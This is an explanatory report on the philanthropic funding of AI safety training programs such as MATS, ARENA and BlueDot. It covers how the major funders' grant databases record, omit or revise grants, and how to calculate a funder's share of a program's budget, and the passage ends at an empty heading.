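# Who funds AI safety training and fellowship programs: what the grant records show

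## What are AI safety training programs, and who are their main philanthropic funders?

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, either through human misuse or by acting in ways its developers did not intend. The field includes technical research, such as methods for testing how a model will behave and keeping it under human control, and work on law and policy, called AI governance.

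AI safety training programs bring newcomers into the field. Most of these programs developed outside universities, award no degree and charge participants little or nothing. They therefore depend on donations, most of which have come from a handful of philanthropic funders.

### Kinds of program and what they cost

The least intensive programs are introductory courses. BlueDot Impact, which started in 2022, teaches online, where participants do the reading and then discuss it in small groups with a facilitator. Participants don't need housing or a salary, so the money goes mainly to staff, facilitators and software, and adding another group costs little. BlueDot now also makes grants. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest of funders kept up to date by the grantmaking platform Manifund, BlueDot had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million by November 1, 2026, nearly all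 of them that year.

A bootcamp teaches full-time for a few weeks. The Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA), for example, brings people to London to practise machine-learning engineering, the programming skill that much technical safety research requires. It has to pay for teachers, office space, travel, lodging and compute, meaning the processors or paid access to AI models that participants use in exercises.

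AI Safety Camp is a part-time research camp. Participants keep their jobs or studies and work in small teams, mostly online, on a project their team leader proposed. A camp like this needs no housing or office. Its main expense is organizers' pay, and stipends (living allowances for participants) depend on the budget.

Full-time mentored fellowships cost the most per participant. MATS, originally short for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, pairs each fellow with an established researcher for about three months, mainly in Berkeley or London. It pays for stipends, housing, desks, compute and program staff. Most mentors work at AI companies, universities or research nonprofits, and grant records don't include the time they spend mentoring.

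If a donor leaves, a course or an online camp can run for a season on volunteers, but a fellowship that has promised stipends and signed a lease can cut back far less.

### How the money travels

A grant is money that a funder gives for some purpose and does not expect back. Funders announce the award, which is the sum they have decided to give, and may pay it out over several years. In January 2025, Open Philanthropy "recommended" £845,790, or about $1.04 million, for ARENA, according to the copy of the grant entry in Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator*. Open Philanthropy used the word "recommended" because its staff chose the grants, but the money belonged to the donors they advised.

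Some grants pay for one project or cohort, while others are general support, which the recipient may spend on anything within its mission. BlueDot's largest known grant, $25.6 million over three years from Open Philanthropy in 2025, is general support.

Many small programs have no charitable status of their own, so they use a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives and holds money on a project's behalf. For example, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant list shows Ashgro, Inc. as the receiving charity for AI Safety Camp in 2026. The list shows $90,000 for the camp from the Estonian investor Jaan Tallinn, with a further $28,000 entered beside it, and $137,000 from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Ashgro is also the receiving charity for several unrelated projects on the list, so its total income would be a poor measure of the camp's.

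A donor-advised fund can hide who the donor is. A donor pays money into an account at a public charity and later recommends where it should go, and the charity makes the gift in its own name. The Survival and Flourishing Fund keeps such an account at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, so someone who read only the foundation's tax filings might never see Tallinn's name.

In regranting, a funder gives other people budgets and lets them choose the recipients. The FTX Future Fund, which the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried financed, gave independent part-time grantmakers budgets of between $250,000 and a few million dollars. It began with 21 grantmakers, according to its *Announcing the Future Fund’s regranting program* (2022). The fund reasoned that a large funder does not always hear about the best opportunities, and that well-placed people might.

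### The four funders

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many of them saw AI as one of the greatest dangers of the century well before the public took much interest, and much of the early money for AI safety came from donors in or near the movement.

Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 18, 2025, is by far the largest of these funders. It began as a partnership between GiveWell, an organization that recommends charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) states that for most of the years that followed, it operated mainly as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures". The organization chose the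 new name to signal that other donors were welcome, and it turned its internal divisions into funds that outsiders could join.

Coefficient Giving (2025) reported more than $100 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2024, and its *2025 Letter from the CEO* put the 2025 figure above $200 million, roughly a fifth of everything the organization directed that year. Those totals cover every cause it supports, from malaria to farm animals, so the outside share of its AI safety funding could be higher or lower than a fifth.

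Staff make the decisions at Coefficient Giving. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), a typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. The organization committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and in September 2026 it expected to pass $1 billion for the year. Field-building means recruiting, training and connecting people, so training programs compete for only part of those sums.

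The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) dates from 2017 and was a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's central organizations. It pooled gifts from many donors. A small group of managers, most of whom had other jobs in the field, chose the grants part-time. They were willing to fund individuals and untested projects that larger funders passed over, and MATS was among their early grantees. Some of the gifts were large. *July 2021*, a payout report by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, records $675,000 from Tallinn and lists 18 grants worth $982,469.

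Tallinn, who made his fortune as a founding engineer of Skype, is also behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). It started in 2019 with about $2 million from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that had received the money from him. SFF calls itself a "virtual fund" because it mainly organizes applications and advice for people who give their own money.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) uses a method called the S-Process, in which outside evaluators, called recommenders, estimate how much good a further dollar would do at each applicant organization. The funder also supplies figures, and both sets determine the awards, according to the *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). Alongside the main rounds, about 40 people have budgets of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 each for faster "Speculation Grants". Tallinn was the sole funder of the 2025 round.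 Moskovitz joined him in the 2026 main round and accounted for $29.03 million of the $63.13 million recommended, according to Manifund.

The FTX Future Fund lasted nine months. When it launched in February 2022, it promised to give at least $100 million that year and possibly as much as $1 billion (FTX Future Fund, 2022). Most of the money was to come from Sam Bankman-Fried, with major contributions from three of his business associates. Bankman-Fried had set out at age 20 to "earn to give", an effective altruist term for taking well-paid work in order to donate the proceeds. Five staff members ran the fund. Besides using regrantors, they held an open call that drew more than 1,700 applications, of which they funded 69. When Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, failed, all five resigned on November 10 (Reynolds, 2022).

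The four funders differ widely in average grant size. Each average below is the funder's total divided by its number of grants.

| Funder and period | Total | Grants | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, 2025 (its AI fund and its general fund for global catastrophic risks) | $409.3 million | 232 | about $1.8 million |
| FTX Future Fund, part of 2022 (including investments) | about $132 million | 262 | about $500,000 |
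| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2025 | $34.3 million | 88 | about $390,000 |
| Long-Term Future Fund, 2017 to August 2026 | just under $35 million | more than 820 | about $42,000 |

Averages are only a rough guide here, especially for Coefficient, whose grants range from $12,000 to $160 million. But the order of the rows matches how the funders describe themselves. The LTFF provided initial funding, and Coefficient funds organizations that already have staff and expansion plans.

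These are no longer the only large funders of AI safety. Manifund's digest ranks Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, second to Coefficient in 2025 with $60 million, and forecasts that the OpenAI Foundation will give $250 million in 2026. A program's income is hard to trace to either funder. Longview gives most of its money by recommending grants to its clients, and as of November 1, 2026, the OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of the AI grants it said in June it was finalizing.

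### The end of the Long-Term Future Fund

After FTX collapsed, more people sought funding from the LTFF. It made 263 grants worth about $9.1 million in the year to March 2023, compared with 34 worth about $1.3 million in 2020, and its part-time managers struggled to answer applicants on time. Its grantmaking later declined, and its public database shows 20 grants worth $1.2 million for 2025.

The managers closed the LTFF in August 2026. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* gives their reasons. Few other funders had made AI safety grants in 2017, but by the time the LTFF closed, several ran large operations for the small grants in which it had specialized. The managers also had other work that they thought more valuable. Finally, grants to individuals, to companies and to work close to politics created legal and reputational risks for the Centre for Effective Altruism,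 which hosted the fund, and the post's author admitted to "shaping what I was willing to consider around CEA's operational realities". The author called this a reasonable trade for the Centre to make, but the managers did not want to keep making it.

About $3.7 million remained. The managers set aside roughly $2.8 million for existing applicants and similar projects, and they planned to distribute most of it through Lightcone Commons, a new platform that uses a version of SFF's S-Process. The other $0.9 million became a seed grant for a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. EA Funds, the Centre's grantmaking arm, launched the new fund at the same time, with Lowe Lundin as its full-time head. The managers did not pass on the LTFF's name because they thought its reputation rested on the judgment of particular people and that a new team should earn its own.

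The closure removed little funding, since the LTFF gave away less in all of 2025 than Coefficient committed to AI safety in two days on average. But it may have removed a place where anyone with an idea for a training program could apply at any time without an introduction. The LTFF's successor, EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, is supposed to continue that role. It lists training among the things it supports and $10,000 to $150,000 as its usual grant size, but none of its grants had appeared in the public database by November 1, 2026.

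### Why it matters who pays

A program that relies on one funder is exposed to that funder's problems. *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, the resignation letter from Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, warned grantees that the fund would probably be unable to honor many of its commitments. An organization that had hired people based on such a commitment was in trouble through no fault of its own. Nothing suggests that Good Ventures is fragile in the way FTX was, but a solvent donor can still change its priorities, so a program with one large backer has to care about that donor's plans almost as much as its own. The sums are also much larger now. Kairos, which supports university AI safety groups and other routes into the field, announced $50 million from Coefficient for two years of work. It had doubled in size in six months and planned to double again in the next six. An organization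 growing that fast on one funder's money will need a very large renewal when the two years are up.

The other reason is independence from effective altruism, where many of the programs began. The Open Philanthropy team that paid for much of the training used to be called "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)", according to Open Philanthropy's *Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building*. Longtermism is the view that protecting the far future is among the most important moral tasks. The name has changed, but Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* still lists projects that strengthen the movement among the things the successor fund supports. This is evidence of the funder's aims, but weaker evidence about the programs, since a bootcamp can take the money and teach only machine learning, and a grant of general support leaves the curriculum to the people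 who run the program. Money can also shape a program less visibly, through what its directors decide not to propose, as the LTFF's managers found with their host.

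## What does an entry in each grant database record, and what can go missing?

All four funders have published lists of their grants, but the figures in them measure different things. Coefficient Giving lists awards, while the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) listed what it paid out. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) lists the sums it has recommended its donors give, some of which later change. The FTX Future Fund's list stops in 2022 and includes awards the fund never paid. The lists also leave out some grants, sometimes because the recipient wanted privacy and sometimes because staff hadn't yet added them.

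### Coefficient Giving

The table below shows the fields for a typical grant, *AI Safety Support — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0*. The grant to MATS dates from May 2024, when the funder was still called Open Philanthropy.

| Field | Content | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Title | AI Safety Support — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0 | The recipient, then the purpose |
| Focus area | Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building | The funder's own category for the grant |
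| Organization name | AI Safety Support | The body that received the money for MATS |
| Amount | $2,381,609 | The sum awarded, in this case the total of two grants |
| Award date | May 2024 | The month of the award |

The entry's short description doesn't split the $2,381,609 between the two grants, so readers can't compare what the funder gave for MATS's sixth and seventh cohorts. MATS's name appears only in the title and description, so a search of the organization field for "MATS" would miss this entry.

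The company that employs most of Coefficient's staff generally doesn't pay grants itself. It sends a formal recommendation to an affiliated company or an outside partner, such as the Good Ventures Foundation or the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, according to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*. The partner does its own legal checks before deciding. More than 99.5% of the grants Coefficient conditionally approved were funded, and most of the exceptions came at the grantee's request. In 2024 the median wait for payment ranged from 22 days for US nonprofits to 76 days for universities abroad.

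For a simple grant, an award is good evidence that a payment followed within weeks or months. Large grants can include money that depends on later conditions. Coefficient's biggest AI safety award, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organization. Resolution's post *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* divides the sum into a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on hiring and on how much computing power the work needs. A database entry that listed only the $160 million total would overstate what Resolution could count on.

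Amounts also change after publication. Recipients of a grant for a specific project have to return unused money or ask for an extension, according to Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)*. Longterm Wiki's *Study and Training Related to AI Policy Careers — Scholarship Support* records a correction for $700 returned in September 2020. In a larger correction, Open Philanthropy once listed $443,716 for research led by Owain Evans on whether AI models have "situational awareness", but Good Ventures' *AI Safety Support — Situational Awareness Research* now shows $408,971, with a note that the amount changed in September 2025 and no reason for the change.

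That entry also merges grants to AI Safety Support, Effective Ventures Foundation USA and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), but its organization field lists only AI Safety Support. Anyone who totaled grants by that field would credit AI Safety Support with the whole sum and BERI with none. This matters for training programs because AI Safety Support and BERI have both also received money on behalf of MATS.

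Dates can be ambiguous too. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI MATS Program* combines three grants to BERI, worth $1,008,127, for the second cohort of MATS, then called SERI MATS. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI MATS Program (2022)* dates the award to June 2022. But when Open Philanthropy announced $2,047,268 for the third cohort, it referred to its "April 2022 support" for the previous one. Perhaps the three grants had different dates. The two-month discrepancy doesn't affect annual totals here, but one like it could put another grant in the wrong quarter, or in the wrong year if the award was made in winter.

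Grants that Open Philanthropy recommended appear both in its own database and in the list that Good Ventures publishes. The Good Ventures list is useful for checking a date or an old amount, but adding the two together would count the same money twice.

Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants* says the organization publishes the "vast majority" of its grants, typically within a few months. Staff sometimes wait for the grantee to announce the grant first, and in rare cases they publish nothing because publicity could endanger the grantee or make the work much less effective. An older policy, Open Philanthropy's *Our Process for Publishing Grant Pages*, gave as examples grantees in countries whose governments target people who run charitable projects, and grantees in contentious politics whose opponents could use the information to prepare. Any such exceptions in AI safety training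 are more likely to involve policy programs than machine-learning bootcamps.

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient) stopped naming most individual grantees in 2023 and removed some names from older pages. It also grouped scholarships, so one 2022 entry shows $2,426,491 for biosecurity scholarships and gives the recipient as "Scholarship (Various)". Its entries have also become less informative because, until mid-2025, it wrote a page with a short summary for most grants, and the summary often connected a payment to a particular cohort.

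When money passes through another grantmaker, the final grants can be missing from the original funder's database. Open Philanthropy managed a pooled fund for work on lead poisoning, treated the fund as a grantee, and left the fund's own grants to a separate website. Something similar has happened in AI safety. According to Manifund, Coefficient handed its career development and transition funding to BlueDot Impact in September 2026, along with a grant to support it. Readers have to check BlueDot's records to find out which individuals or projects eventually receive that money.

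Coefficient has also announced some grants that its database doesn't list. On November 1, 2026, Manifund could not find the $160 million for Resolution, which Coefficient had announced in July. It also could not find more than $70 million for Redwood Research, a technical safety lab, or $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is establishing. Coefficient had written publicly about all three, so secrecy can't explain the omissions. The cause is probably delay, which was not yet very long by Coefficient's own standard of "a few months."

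The figures for 2025 don't match either. Coefficient says it committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2025, while its AI fund lists $324.3 million for the year. The amount missing could be more or less than the $26.7 million difference, because the two figures may not cover the same grants. Some field-building may be in Coefficient's general fund for global catastrophic risks, which lists another $85.0 million, and the AI fund's list may include policy work that the $351 million leaves out.

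Even a published total can change. The general fund's 2025 total was $97.0 million in mid-September 2026 and later fell to $85.0 million. Manifund concluded from this that Coefficient re-dates or reclassifies some grants. In the first half of October, a newly added grant raised the same fund's 2026 total from $45.1 million to $46.3 million. Any total from this database therefore needs the date it was looked up.

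### The Long-Term Future Fund

The LTFF shares a database with the other funds run by EA Funds. According to *EA Funds has a public grants database*, each entry gives the fund, a summary of the project, the grantee and the payout amount. Entries also give the quarter. One entry from the third quarter of 2023 lists the grantee as "(Anonymous)", with a payout of $52,200 for a six-month MATS extension to work on a paper about disempowerment.

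That money supported one researcher's further work, not the program. A search for "MATS" can therefore return both stipends for individuals and grants that paid for the program itself, so adding up every result would overstate how much of MATS's budget came from the LTFF. The grants for the program include one of $316,000 from June 2022, which *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists among its highlights.

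The database replaced long payout reports in which managers explained their decisions. Those reports took a lot of time and came out late, but unlike the database, they state how much the fund left out. The table compares the report by Bergal and colleagues with the next one, by Zhang, Parikh and colleagues.

| | January 2022 to April 2023 | May 2023 to March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended | $13.0 million | $6.29 million |
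| Paid | $12.16 million | $5.36 million |
| Grants paid | 327 | 141 |
| Left out at the grantee's request | 52 grantees, $1.41 million | 13 grantees, $0.53 million |
| Listed without a name | no figure | 25 grantees, $0.79 million |

The gap between the amounts recommended and paid was about 6% in the earlier period and 15% in the later one, much wider than at Coefficient. Part of the gap is due to timing, as with a $220,000 stipend for the alignment researcher Alexander Turner that the managers had approved but not yet paid when the 2023 report was written. Some grantees also need less than the full amount. Gabriel Mukobi, for example, graduated early from Stanford, where the fund was covering his tuition. The 2023 report's heading gives total grants as $12.6 million, which matches neither the recommended sum nor the paid one.

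About a tenth of the money the fund paid out went to grantees who asked to be left out of its public reports. Including the anonymous entries, about a quarter of the payments in the later period have no public entry naming the recipient.

EA Funds made public reports optional because some people had told it they weren't applying for fear of one. A reply under *Public reports are now optional for EA Funds grantees* explains that applicants might worry about future employers, for instance, or want money for mental health support. Established organizations could opt out too, but the post warned that this might slightly reduce their chance of a grant. An organization that runs a training program therefore had more reason than an individual to accept a public report.

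The sizes of the hidden grants only weakly support the idea that they went mostly to individuals. In the earlier period they averaged about $27,000, compared with $37,000 for all grants paid. In the later period they averaged about $41,000, slightly more than the overall $38,000. Linchuan Zhang, the second report's main author, was uneasy about hiding grants and suspected that some grantees asked for anonymity just because having a public funding source can be annoying. At least one other manager disagreed.

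No payout report covers any period after March 2024, so the share left out since then is unknown. Grants have also been added to the database late. In October 2026, EA Funds added seven from the first quarter of the year, raising the LTFF's listed total for 2026 from $0.3 million to $0.69 million. According to Manifund, the database still had only 13 grants after that update, while a chart on EA Funds' site showed 18, totaling $1.52 million.

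### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

SFF's lists are easier to use for small programs than Coefficient's because they record the project separately from the charity that receives the money. The 2026 entry for AI Safety Camp, for example, names the camp as the recipient and Ashgro as the receiving charity, and lists Tallinn's and Moskovitz's contributions separately.

The amounts are SFF's recommendations. For 2025, SFF recommended $34.33 million but expected donors to distribute $34.92 million "in association with" the round. For 2026, the figures were $63.13 million and $63.64 million. The differences are small enough that either total will do for most purposes.

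A donor who makes a matching pledge promises to pay if the recipient raises money from others, so the recipient gets the full amount only if it meets that condition. The list can't show whether it did. Sums listed beside the main amount, like the $28,000 next to Tallinn's $90,000 for AI Safety Camp, shouldn't count as a program's income until its own accounts or a donor's records confirm them.

SFF publishes its recommendations round by round and warns that details may change. The 2026 list totaled $64.58 million when it appeared on September 30 and $63.13 million by October 15. On October 3, SFF publicly withdrew its recommendation for the researcher John Wentworth, citing public statements of his that it found objectionable. He had already received a Speculation Grant, but Manifund notes that his name is no longer among the 2026 recommendations, so someone who read only the current list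 would not learn that he had received anything.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists simulated amounts that are easy to mistake for grants. SFF simulated what each organization would have received if the round had had another $5 million or $15 million to distribute, and published the results to help other donors decide where to give. The list shows $90,000 for MATS Research, Inc. in the first case and $220,000 in the second. The larger figure includes the smaller, so adding them would count the $90,000 twice.

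### The FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund listed its grants and investments on its website, with the recipient, purpose and amount of each, and the list survives in web archives. Nobody will revise it, which is an advantage over the other databases. But it is also the least reliable guide to payments, because no later version marks the commitments that went unpaid after the staff resigned.

An entry is therefore evidence only that the fund decided to support a program. Evidence that the money arrived has to come from the recipient, its accounts or court records of the bankruptcy, even for awards from early 2022, since a grantee may have expected the money in installments.

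### Checking the lists against other records

Trace, a public database that Manifund built in 2026, is the quickest way to search several funders at once. At launch, it covered more than 4,500 grants from over 700 funders, totaling $2.8 billion in AI safety funding, according to *Announcing Trace*. Its sources include the grant lists of all four funders (the FTX Future Fund's comes from its archived site), US tax filings, and disclosures by some recipients. Searching for a program can turn up donors whose records a reader wouldn't have thought to check.

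A Trace entry copied from the funder's own list isn't independent confirmation of the grant. If Coefficient has merged two grants or left one out, Trace will usually have the same error. AI assigns most of the cause tags, and Manifund warns that they may be inaccurate, so a total for "training programs" or "field-building" based on them needs checking by hand. Manifund also warns that one of its older sources, Vipul Naik's Donations List Website, contains data that nobody has fully vetted.

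When a funder publishes little, Manifund enters an estimate and marks it as such. For example, Trace lists a total of $47 million for the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a pooled fund that moves quickly to fill gaps, but itemizes only 9% of that. Such an estimate is useful for judging the funder's size but not a program's budget, because it doesn't show who received the money. Records can also be out of date. As of late August 2026, Trace had last updated its SFF data on August 26, about five weeks before SFF published its 2026 recommendations.

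Tax filings are better evidence of payment. Most US charities must file an annual return, Form 990, with the Internal Revenue Service. The return gives the charity's total contributions and spending for the year, and grantmaking charities must also list US organizations to which they gave more than $5,000. Private foundations instead file Form 990-PF, which lists the grants they paid. Grantable, a directory of grantmakers, counts 493 grants worth $357.5 million from the Good Ventures Foundation in 2024.

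A program missing from that foundation's return may still have received Good Ventures' money. Coefficient often recommends grants from donor-advised funds at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and the National Philanthropic Trust, whose returns name neither the donor nor Coefficient. The public version of the recipient charity's return leaves out donors' names. Together, the two filings can show that one charity paid another a certain sum in a certain year, but often not who recommended the grant.

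The returns can even make a program look more independent than it is. Many US charities must show that enough of their support comes from the public to keep their status. Coefficient Giving tells its grantees that money from its two donor-advised funds counts as public support, but money from the Good Ventures Foundation does not. So a program could report broad public support even if nearly all its income came from grants that one funder recommended.

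A program with a fiscal sponsor has no return of its own. Returns are also slow to appear, because a charity with an extension can file more than ten months after its financial year ends. If a charity's financial year is the calendar year, its return for 2026 will not appear before 2027.

For programs based in England, the equivalent records are accounts filed with the Charity Commission and Companies House. Charity accounts normally separate restricted money, which donors gave for a particular purpose, from money the trustees can spend freely, and some name major funders in the notes. They are therefore good for checking whether and when a large award arrived. A small company that isn't a charity may disclose much less. It can file a balance sheet without an income statement, and the balance sheet shows roughly what the company owns and owes but not what it received that year.

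Recipients' own donor lists can fill in what the tax filings leave out. MATS publishes one, and so does BERI, which received some of MATS's early money. On its *Transparency* page, BERI names the person or organization behind a donor-advised fund where possible, even if the legal donor was a public charity. A Form 990 doesn't show that link. BERI also publishes audited accounts for several years, which readers can use to check the totals.

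BERI names only donors who have given explicit permission and combines the rest into an "all others" line for each year. Some of those donors may not mind being named, since BERI had not contacted many of them or had not heard back. Once BERI has entered all of a year's gifts, the "all others" total is the most that any unnamed donor could have given, which limits how much of BERI's income a missing funder could account for. The list covers BERI as a whole, which supports many projects besides MATS.

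## How is a funder's share of a program's budget worked out?

A funder's share of a program's budget is the amount the funder gave divided by the program's total budget. The grant databases don't include program budgets. Adding up a funder's entries isn't enough to work out how much it gave, because some databases list awards and others list payments, and because part of the money may reach the program through another organization.

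### The program, the year and the names

A funder's share depends on which activities count as the program. BlueDot Impact runs courses but also makes grants, so its income pays for more than training. Dividing a grant for the courses by that whole income would understate how much the courses depend on the funder. General support is harder to assign because the recipient can spend it on either activity. If the accounts show spending by activity, dividing the grant in the same proportions is a fair guess. Otherwise, the fallback is to split it equally. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which compiles international aid statistics, did this in a survey of large foundations, splitting a grant equally among countries when the foundation knew which countries had shared it but not how much each received.

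The program's own financial year is the best period for calculating a funder's share, because the program's accounts follow that year. But funders date awards by the month of decision and programs plan by cohort, so money for a summer fellowship may appear in the previous year's accounts.

The next step is to search for the program's legal name, any former names, its fiscal sponsors and its hosts, since it may have received money under any of them. For example, Open Philanthropy's support for the sixth and seventh MATS cohorts has one entry under AI Safety Support and another, *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0*, under MATS's own name. Entries with near-identical titles can also be two versions of one grant, so comparing their amounts and dates before adding them helps avoid double counting. The two MATS entries differ in both, which suggests but doesn't prove that they are separate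 grants.

### What to divide by

A hypothetical program received $1 million in one year. Funder A gave it $500,000. A pooled fund that gets half its money from A gave $200,000. Another $100,000 of A's money came through a fiscal sponsor, and the last $200,000 came from donors not named in any public record.

A's own payment is 50% of the program's income. If the program spent only $750,000 and saved the rest, the same payment would be 67% of its spending. If A was also behind much of the other money, its share of spending could exceed 100%, because a program can receive more than it spends. A's share of income can't exceed 100%, because income includes every dollar counted as A's.

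When a program pays its costs from savings, a funder's share is better measured against the program's spending than its income. Income that year may be close to zero, which would make even a small gift look like most of the program's support. Averaging over several years solves the same problem.

If a program publishes no accounts, a reader can estimate its budget by multiplying its cost per participant by the number of participants. With 50 participants at $18,000 each, the invented program would have a budget of $900,000, and A's payment would be 56% of it. The estimate is only as accurate as the cost figure. An online course may quote only the low cost of adding one more student, and multiplying that by enrollment leaves out most of the budget and overstates every funder's share.

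Researchers who don't have a program's accounts sometimes divide a funder's grant by the sum of the grants they have found. For the invented program that sum is $800,000, because nobody can find the unnamed donors' grants, and A's direct share rises from 50% to 62.5%. Someone who had found only A's grant would get 100%. The more grants a researcher misses, the larger the share of the best-documented funder appears, and in AI safety that funder is usually Coefficient Giving.

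Income is incomplete too, because it leaves out much of the help a program gets for free. According to the US Internal Revenue Service's guidance, *Exempt organizations annual reporting requirements*, charities report donated property as a contribution but not volunteers' time or other donated services. A share of income is therefore close to a share of the program's money, but it doesn't cover everything the program uses.

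### Awards, payments and grants that last several years

The numerator can be the amount the funder awarded or the amount it paid, but not a mixture of the two. Payments are better for calculating a single year's share. In its climate finance statistics, the OECD counts what governments paid to international organizations, because multi-year agreements would make totals based on commitments jump from year to year.

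Coefficient publishes total awards rather than yearly payments, so the payments usually have to be estimated. The simplest way is to spread the award evenly over the period it covers, as the OECD did in its foundation survey when a foundation reported only commitments. BlueDot's three-year grant of $25.6 million would come to about $8.5 million a year. This is a guess, since the funder may pay more in later years as an organization grows, or pay everything at the start. Spreading also makes no sense for a grant that paid for one cohort.

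Suppose the $500,000 from A was half of a two-year award of $1 million, and the invented program raises another $500,000 a year from everyone else. The table shows A's direct share calculated in four ways.

| A's money | The program's income | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | Cash received | 50% | 50% |
| Whole award in year 1 | Whole award in year 1, plus other income | 67% | 0% |
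| Whole award in year 1 | Cash received | 100% | 0% |
| Payments | Whole award in year 1, plus other income | 33% | 100% |

The top two rows are consistent, though the 67% and 0% need an explanation beside them. The bottom two mix awards with payments. One falsely makes A look like a sole funder that stopped funding the program after a year, and the other like a minor donor that took over the funding. All four methods give 50% if the sum covers both years, so it is often safest to calculate the share over the whole grant period.

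The mismatch in the bottom row can easily happen by accident, because accounting rules can put a multi-year grant into one year's income. *Why the Distinction Matters*, a guide from the US accounting firm PKF O'Connor Davies, gives the example of a foundation that commits $500,000 to an education project over five years. If the grant is unconditional, the foundation records the full $500,000 as an expense in the year of the commitment, even though it pays in installments. If the grant instead requires the recipient to enroll at least 200 students a year, and lets the foundation stop paying otherwise, the foundation records the expense only as the recipient meets that condition. A payment schedule or a duty to send reports doesn't by itself make a grant conditional.

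Recipients apply the same test. According to PwC's *Conditions on contributions*, they record unconditional gifts immediately and wait to record conditional ones. Similarly, UK charities normally record a grant when they receive it or it becomes receivable, unless it has performance conditions, according to Cooper Parry's *New Charities SORP 2026*.

A US tax return can show a multi-year grant all in the first year or spread over the years it is paid. In the part of the return that tests public support, the IRS lets a charity that uses accrual accounting (which records income when it is due, not when cash arrives) report a three-year pledge in the first year, discounted because some of the money comes later. A charity that uses the cash method reports only what it receives each year. Form 990 shows which method the charity uses.

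Funders don't end up paying for every grant they approve. In late 2021 the LTFF distributed about $2.08 million, but Bergal, Habryka and colleagues also report three approved grants, worth $102,000, that the applicants later withdrew. The managers referred two more, worth $110,000, to private funders, so any payment for those two came from the private funders.

A pledge is weaker evidence than an award. Candid, a US nonprofit that compiles data on grants, leaves pledges out of its grant totals because its researchers can almost never tell whether a funder kept its promise, and because counting both a pledge and a later grant could count the same money twice (Clerkin, 2025, *3 pitfalls to avoid when analyzing the dollars going to your cause*).

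### Money that came through intermediaries

The remaining work is to trace the money that A didn't pay directly. Let I be the program's income and D the funder's direct payments, including those from a donor-advised fund. For each intermediary, multiply what it paid the program by the share of its money that came from the funder. T is the sum of those results. U is the income that nobody can trace to a donor. Then:

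- Direct share = D ÷ I
- Look-through share = (D + T) ÷ I
- Upper bound = (D + T + U) ÷ I

For the invented program, the formulas give 50%, 70% and 90%.

| Source of income | Amount | A's money, direct | A's money, look-through | A's money, upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funder A | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Pooled fund, half A's money | $200,000 | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
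| Fiscal sponsor with A's money | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Unnamed donors | $200,000 | $0 | $0 | $200,000 |
| Total | $1,000,000 | $500,000 | $700,000 | $900,000 |
| Share of income | | 50% | 70% | 90% |

The last 10% is the other half of the pooled fund's grant, which came from the fund's other donors.

Money given through a fiscal sponsor is usually simple to attribute, provided that a record links A's grant to the program. For pooled funds, the table assumes that half of every dollar from the fund is A's, but A may have given its money for a particular purpose. A's look-through share would be 60% if the other donors covered all of the $200,000 the program received from the fund, and 80% if A covered it all. In the second case, the upper bound would also rise from 90% to 100%, so the 90% upper bound holds only if the fund mixes its donors' money.

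Governments face the same problem when they give to international agencies, and the OECD's *Creditor Reporting System* (2024) describes a method for handling it. In its example, 10% of the World Food Programme's core spending goes to Sudan, and a donor gives the agency $50 million for its core work. The OECD credits the donor with 10% of that gift, or $5 million, as aid to Sudan.

That method suits the OECD, which wants to measure how much each donor gives, but it can give the wrong share of a training program's budget. Suppose the pooled fund took in $2 million, half of it from A, but paid out only $1 million that year. The program's $200,000 was 20% of those payments, so the OECD's method would credit A with 20% of its $1 million, or $200,000, which is the program's entire grant. The fund's other donors would together be credited with another $200,000, so the total would be twice what the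 program received. The look-through formula avoids this by starting with the money the program received.

A pooled fund may hold money from one year to the next, just as international lenders can take three years or more to draw on a contribution, according to the OECD. Averaging each donor's share of the fund over two or three years will therefore usually be more accurate than using a single year's share.

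Because of fees, a program may receive less than a donor pays. The grant platform Lightcone Commons, for example, charges 5% on top of its grants, according to Manifund. If a donor pays $105,000 and the program receives $100,000, only the $100,000 counts when calculating the program's income and the donor's share of it.

### Counting the same money twice

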